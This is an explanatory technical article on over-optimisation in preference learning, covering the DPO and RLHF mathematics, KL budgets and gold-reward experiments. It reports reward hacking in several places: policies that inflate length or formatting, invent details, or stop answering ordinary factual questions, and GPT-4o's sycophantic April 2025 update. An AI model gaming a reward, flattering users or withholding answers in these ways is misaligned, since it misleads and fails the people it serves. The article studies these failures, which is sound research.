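# Over-optimisation in preference learning and the regularisers that limit it

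## From preference labels to a trained policy

Preference learning is a stage of language model training. Annotators, who may be people or other models, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers use comparisons because they are often easier to collect than expert answers.

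A set of preference labels supports only a limited conclusion about how much better one response is than another. Over-optimisation happens when training pushes the learned score past that limit, and the quality of the responses then stalls or falls. A regulariser is a term, target or weight that developers build into the training to restrain it. To judge whether a regulariser works, we first need to know where the limit lies, which we can find with a little mathematics.

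Developers can use preference labels to train a language model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which merges these two stages by training the language model directly on the labelled pairs, with a loss derived algebraically from the RLHF objective.

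### The Bradley-Terry model

In this section, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to $x$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

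For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, let $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines this probability as an average over annotators, so the randomness comes from which annotator is asked. Each label is a single yes-or-no draw from this distribution, and nobody observes $p^*$ directly.

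The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties this probability to a reward $r^*(x, y)$ for each response:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. Elo chess ratings use the same formula with a different scale.

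*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about annotators that lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has one fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Real preferences can violate these assumptions, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A later section covers the consequences.

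Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Add any quantity $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and it drops out:

$$\big(r^*(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r^*(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2).$$

Comparing responses to one prompt cannot show whether they are all good or all bad, but it does determine the scale of the rewards. If the rewards correctly predict that 80% of annotators prefer one response to another, doubling every reward would raise the prediction to 94%, and enough labels would show that to be wrong.

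Inverting the logistic function gives the reward gap that a preference probability $p$ implies:

$$r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of $p$, which is the target gap for the pair. Suppose that 8 of 10 annotators prefer response A to response B, and that the true probability is 0.8, although the 95% interval from ten annotators is roughly 0.49 to 0.94. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the target gap is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Most datasets have far fewer labels per pair. As Sun and colleagues point out, annotators typically compare a given response with another only once, so any estimate of $p$ has to draw on what the model has learned from other pairs.

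### Fitting a reward model

Let $y_w$ be the preferred response in a labelled pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. The standard way to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. This amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

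where the expectation is an average over the dataset. Developers often start the network from a copy of the language model and add a final layer that outputs one number.

The minimum of this loss is easy to find for a single pair with many labels. Let $d$ be the reward that the model gives A minus the reward it gives B, and let a share $p$ of the labels favour A. The average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

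and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$. The derivative is zero when the predicted probability equals the true one, which means when $d$ equals the log-odds of $p$. For the 8-of-10 pair this puts the minimum at 1.39, where the loss is about 0.50 rather than zero, because no reward gap can predict labels on which people disagree. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the general statement: a function of a prompt and two responses minimises the expected logistic loss if and only if it equals the preference log-odds (almost everywhere). So with enough labels per pair the loss has its minimum at the target gap. With a single label per pair the observed share is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite, a difficulty that gets its own section below.

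### The penalty for drift and its optimum

Once the reward model is in place, RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. The starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that has usually been through fine-tuning on good example answers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

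$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

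This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and write the objective as a single average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

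Now define a new distribution by weighting the reference policy with the exponential of the reward, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

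The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the exponential weighting steeper, so the same rewards move the policy further. Adding $f(x)$ to every reward changes nothing here either, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels between the numerator and $Z(x)$. The formula is of little direct use for training because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to add up. This is one reason why RLHF uses reinforcement learning.

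### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO runs the same formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable constant is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Take two responses to that prompt, and write $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at each. In the difference between the two rewards the constant occurs twice with opposite signs:

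$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big(\beta\log\rho_1 + \beta\log Z(x)\big) - \big(\beta\log\rho_2 + \beta\log Z(x)\big).$$

The two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel for the same reason that $f(x)$ cancelled in the Bradley-Terry formula. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that a language model can compute.

The last step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Its implicit reward for a response, and its implicit reward gap for a labelled pair, are

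$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The difference in square brackets is the response's log-ratio. Substituting the gap $\Delta_\theta$ into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big].$$

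Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form does not limit which preferences they can represent, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability and the policy can take any shape. Among rewards that differ only by some $f(x)$, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward.

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with a different function inside it, so the earlier result about the minimum still applies. The loss is lowest when each implicit reward gap equals its target gap, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the labels reflect the true probabilities, and the policy is flexible enough. Training overshoots when it pushes a gap past its target.

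### What the gradient does

Training changes the parameters step by step, against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

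The difference in the inner brackets directs the update towards a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The logistic factor $\sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$ scales the update by the probability of the opposite label under the current implicit rewards. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every gap is zero and the factor is 0.5. If the policy has a pair in the wrong order by 2 units of reward, the factor is 0.88. If the order is correct, the factor is 0.2 at a gap of 1.39 and 0.01 at a gap of 4.6. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they removed this weighting.

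The factor shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a label keeps pushing the gap wider even after the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the 8-of-10 example, the gap settles at 1.39 in favour of A because the labels disagree. At that gap, each of the eight labels for A pushes with strength 0.2 and each of the two labels for B pushes the other way with strength 0.8, so each side totals 1.6. At a gap of 3, the labels for A total about 0.4 and the labels for B about 1.9, so training pulls the gap back down. Without the two labels for B, nothing in the loss would oppose the other eight.

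### The size of the shift, and a convention

The implicit reward contains the factor $\beta$, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default (0.5 for summarising forum posts). To reach the target gap of 1.39 at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy must shift the difference between the two log-ratios by $1.39 / 0.1$, or about 13.9 nats. The odds of A against B must therefore rise by a factor of $4^{10}$, a little over a million, relative to the reference policy.

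| Share who prefer A | Target gap | Shift at beta 0.5 (nats) | Shift at beta 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.4 | 22.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9.2 | 46.0 |

A shift of 13.9 nats between responses A and B is less drastic than it looks when the responses are long. If each has 200 tokens and the change spreads evenly over both, it comes to about 0.035 nats per token, or a change of about 3.5% in each token's probability. The effect is drastic for short responses. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy produces them equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would produce A 80% of the time, in line with the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would produce B about once in a million attempts, although a fifth of the annotators prefer B. This is the exact solution of the objective at that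 $\beta$, not an overshoot. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.69 nats in this case, so a shift of 13.9 nats between two responses does not imply a KL divergence of 13.9 nats.

The gap also does not fully determine the probabilities themselves. If the reference policy gives A a log-probability of −200 and B one of −180, a shift of 13.9 nats in favour of A still leaves B more probable than A by about 6 nats. Wills and colleagues stress this point, and add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

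Papers differ on whether a reward gap includes $\beta$. Wills and colleagues include it, writing it as $\tau$, as do Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, also includes it and logs the average gap during training as the "margin". Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the gap as the difference of log-ratios, without the coefficient. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap for the 8-of-10 pair is therefore 1.39 with $\beta$ included and 13.9 without it. From here on, a reward gap includes $\beta$, which puts it on the same scale as the log-odds of the labels.

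## When the learned reward rises and quality does not

The target gap is the size at which the reward gap for one pair of responses should stop growing. Nobody knows the true preference probability for each pair, so researchers usually study over-optimisation indirectly. They increase a learned reward, called the proxy reward, by training a policy on it or selecting responses with it, and track a separate measure of quality, called the gold reward. A gold reward can come from a larger reward model, a stronger judge, or a check on whether answers are correct. Over-optimisation against a proxy is the stretch of training or selection in which the proxy reward keeps rising and the gold reward does not.

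### Plateaus, falls, overfitting and reward hacking

During that stretch the gold reward may plateau, in which case the policy keeps its earlier gains but the extra proxy reward adds nothing. The gold reward may also decline from its peak, sometimes to below its starting point. Papers use the term "over-optimisation" differently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes quality that stops improving and eventually gets worse, while other papers count a plateau on its own as over-optimisation.

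Overfitting is a narrower problem than over-optimisation. An overfitted reward model predicts the labels in its training set better than new labels of the same kind, so testing it on held-out pairs reveals the problem. A reward model can pass that test and still be over-optimised, because the policy moves towards responses that neither set contains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of over-optimisation, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the real aim is the score on everything else.

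"Reward hacking" is more useful as a name for the behaviour that earns reward without improving quality than as a synonym for over-optimisation, which is how many papers use it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

A proxy reward can be wrong without causing over-optimisation. If it equals the gold reward plus a constant, the constant cancels whenever two responses are compared. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the highest-scoring of many samples then cannot systematically lower quality. Errors are harmful when they give high scores to poor responses that the optimiser can reach.

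### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Tracing a whole curve with human annotators would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They had it score pairs of responses from a GPT-3 policy and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, reserved a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Labels without any disagreement imply an infinite reward gap between the two responses, so they afterwards rescaled the proxies to match soft labels from the gold model.

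They optimised against the proxies in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from that policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

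One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 samples, the one with the highest proxy score gave the correct answer, a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 samples, the top one by proxy score answered a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000 samples, the top one answered a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

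Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose gold reward is set to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward. The peaks and zeros follow from the formulas.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d\,(a - b\,d)$ | $d\,(a - b\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
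| Distance at which the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted and differ between the two methods. The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Its caption for the predicted peak scores of best-of-n gives $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the peak's position, not its height. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested up to 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably fails close to the origin.

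If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ in the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. A better proxy might halve $b$, which would move the peak to 25 nats and require about 200 billion samples. With a good enough proxy, best-of-n may therefore never reach the falling part of its curve in practice, while reinforcement learning can keep drifting for as long as training runs.

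Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies barely beat chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one pass, whereas using four times as many comparisons did much better. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

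### KL budgets and early stopping

A KL budget limits how far the policy may drift from the reference policy. Developers can impose one with a penalty, a hard constraint, or early stopping, which means ending training at a chosen KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no advantage over early stopping in their experiments. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a lower divergence. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

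If this holds generally, a KL penalty helps when its strength happens to stop the policy near the peak, and nobody can locate the peak from the proxy reward alone. A KL budget that suits one method also doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward.

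### Why a gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain a fall. Write the proxy reward as $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

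If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of each extra unit of proxy reward is gold reward. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never stops rising, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to proxy errors that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model scores length highly in general, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping.

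This explanation suggests collecting fresh labels on the policy's new responses and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

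### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed reward gap) and SLiC (which stops widening a gap once it reaches a margin). As the gold standard, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the reference summaries for 256 held-out posts. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. With 256 posts, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the conclusions rest on the pattern across runs rather than on single win rates.

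For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch (one pass through the data), then got worse as KL divergence kept growing. Training had not yet used any pair twice at that point, so the decline was not overfitting from repeated passes over the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO declined less, and hardly at all in the largest model, but it also drifted less at the same $\beta$, which may explain part of its advantage. A smaller set of DPO and SLiC runs on Gemma 2 2B, using dialogue data, showed similar trends.

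The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality to decide when to stop DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later described one such stopping rule, which halts training at a $d$ of about 5.5, or roughly 30 nats.

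These experiments relate win rates to KL divergence but do not compare implicit reward gaps with target gaps, so they cannot show that overshoot on the labelled pairs causes the decline. Rafailov and colleagues emphasise another cause, which is that the loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses largely unconstrained.

### How much improvement the labels can support

A KL budget should depend on how much the labels reveal, and the 2022 experiments produced no clean rule for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. Suppose that the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain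 in gold reward over the base policy satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data term comes from a limit on how much the policy can gain by selecting among responses. On average, the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. This bound grows slowly, from $3.7\sigma$ for a thousand draws to $5.3\sigma$ for a million. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the labelled responses are relevant to a new prompt. Even with perfect knowledge of their gold rewards, the policy could only pick the best of about $2pM$ draws. The option of choosing an unlabelled response counts as one more draw, so $N$ is about $1 + 2pM$.

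For the budget term, a standard inequality between a distribution and one that is $K$ nats away from it gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n shows the same relation, since its KL divergence is about $\log n$ nats and it raises the reward by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

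Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large $M$ and $K$, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of this ceiling. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes about $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy chooses the highest-ranked relevant response, or the highest-ranked in a random subset of the relevant responses if the KL budget is small. The result still holds with noisy Bradley-Terry labels if there are enough of them.

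When data are the limit and $p$ is close to 1, the gain grows as the square root of $\log M$. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 multiplies it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 200{,}000}{\log 100{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.21}{11.51}} \approx 1.03,$$

so twice the labels buy about 3% more improvement. A 10% increase would take about 1.1 million comparisons. If only one labelled response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, doubling the data is worth closer to 5%.

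The formula also suggests limiting KL divergence to about $\log(pM)$ nats, which is at most 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons. A higher limit would let the policy move further from its starting point than the labels can support. The rule is hard to apply directly because nobody knows $p$ and because reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than selection does for the same amount of optimisation.

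In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in this reward, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

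Growth this slow is well supported, even if the square root is less certain, but the experiments left other parts of the theory untested. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets grew only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. The best-of-n results also assume perfect early stopping, because the peak was read off the gold reward. The maximum of 8,192 samples amounts to about 8 nats, which is too few to test the suggested budget for the larger datasets. The experiments also trained no policy and used no human labels.

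### Unbacked reward on a plateau

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies, and measured how much of the proxy reward was real. They put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and defined a capture index:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

A value of 0 means the gold reward has risen as much as the proxy, 1 means it has not risen, and anything above 1 means it has fallen. The policies and proxies were Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Each policy trained for 600 steps against each proxy, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005.

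The capture index ended at 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and at 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, so 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Still, gold reward hardly fell, losing at most 0.10 standard deviations from peak to end across the main runs. In one Qwen run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept climbing.

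A flat average over general prompts can hide large changes in behaviour, as two sets of factual questions showed. One set asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, although the starting models already did so in 83% and 95%. The other set asked ordinary factual questions. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that explained how to look something up. After training against it, the Qwen policy gave no answer to 67% of these questions, up from 10%, and the Llama policy gave no answer to 98%, up from 21%. The Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

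More preference data made the proxies harder to exploit. In best-of-n sampling with n = 64, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

### How much of it is length

Writing longer answers is the best-known way to raise the learned reward without improving quality. If annotators tend to prefer the longer of two responses, the learned reward may increase with length regardless of quality. In DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone predicted the implicit reward. Length was a better predictor in small models than in large ones, and under a tight KL budget than under a loose one. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features.

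Adding a length term to the loss raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate in comparisons that controlled for length, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps more than before. At low KL divergence, it did worse than the standard model.

Wang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward in their runs. In the most extreme case, the average response grew from 218 tokens to 847. The estimate is based on correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting, which accounted for 35% when Qwen policies were trained against the Qwen proxy but at most 4% under the Llama proxy. In the Qwen runs, a length penalty cut the average response to 152 tokens but also lowered the win rate against the starting model from 67% to 60%, because some of the extra length had been useful.

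### Why some studies find a collapse

Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty. With a much weaker penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 for coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single exploratory runs and the differences are small, but they are consistent with the 2022 finding that a penalty determines how far along the curve a policy moves. Despite the plateau, the policies moved far from where they began, ending 112 to 261 nats away.

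The quality of the proxy also matters, as the model of Aouad and colleagues shows. Suppose the proxy assigns each response its expected gold reward given all the labels. Then the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward for any policy that relies only on those labels, so a looser KL budget can never reduce the gold reward. The gold reward stops rising once the policy has used all the information in the labels. It falls only if the proxy overrates some responses that the labels give little information about and the optimiser finds those responses.

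The harm from over-optimisation depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are vanishingly rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are only uncommon. With light tails, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. With heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the base model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models tested in the paper appeared light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring for present methods, but other sources of reward may not be.

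Several recent studies have found clear falls in quality. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a small judge that scored each answer against fixed criteria, and a stronger judge re-scored the answers on benchmarks outside the training data. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31% to an average of 28% late in training, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points. A fixed bias in the stronger judge could not explain these falls, because it would shift every score by the same amount, but a bias that changes with the policy might.

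Correct answers are a more reliable measure of quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more samples.

| Study | What the optimiser pushed up | Measure of quality | Course of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models, mostly with no KL penalty | Larger reward model | Rises, then falls |
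| Rafailov and colleagues | Implicit reward in DPO, IPO and SLiC | GPT-4 win rate | Rises, then falls; little fall for IPO at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | Small judge with fixed criteria | Stronger judge, other benchmarks | Rises, then falls by about 3 or 21 points |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Reward score in best-of-n | Correct answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward models, with a KL penalty | Two larger reward models | Rises, then stays flat |

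Theory allows more than one of these shapes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the same analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

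Quality sometimes declines immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at training step 15 to 33% at step 45. Over the full run, its accuracy on a larger test set dropped by 43 percentage points, while its answers gained citations and legal phrasing. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a reading near zero clearly did not rule out a large drop in accuracy. Training software of this kind often logs an average per token, in which case the figure for a whole answer would be far higher.

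### A deployed case: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

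OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and made other changes, such as better use of memory. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the trial.

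The case resembles over-optimisation in that the measures OpenAI relied on looked favourable while something it cared about got worse. It also supports a conjecture by Wang and colleagues that sycophancy would grow under a reward that gave higher scores to agreement, as user ratings may well do. Sycophancy did not grow in their own experiments, because neither proxy scored agreement more highly.

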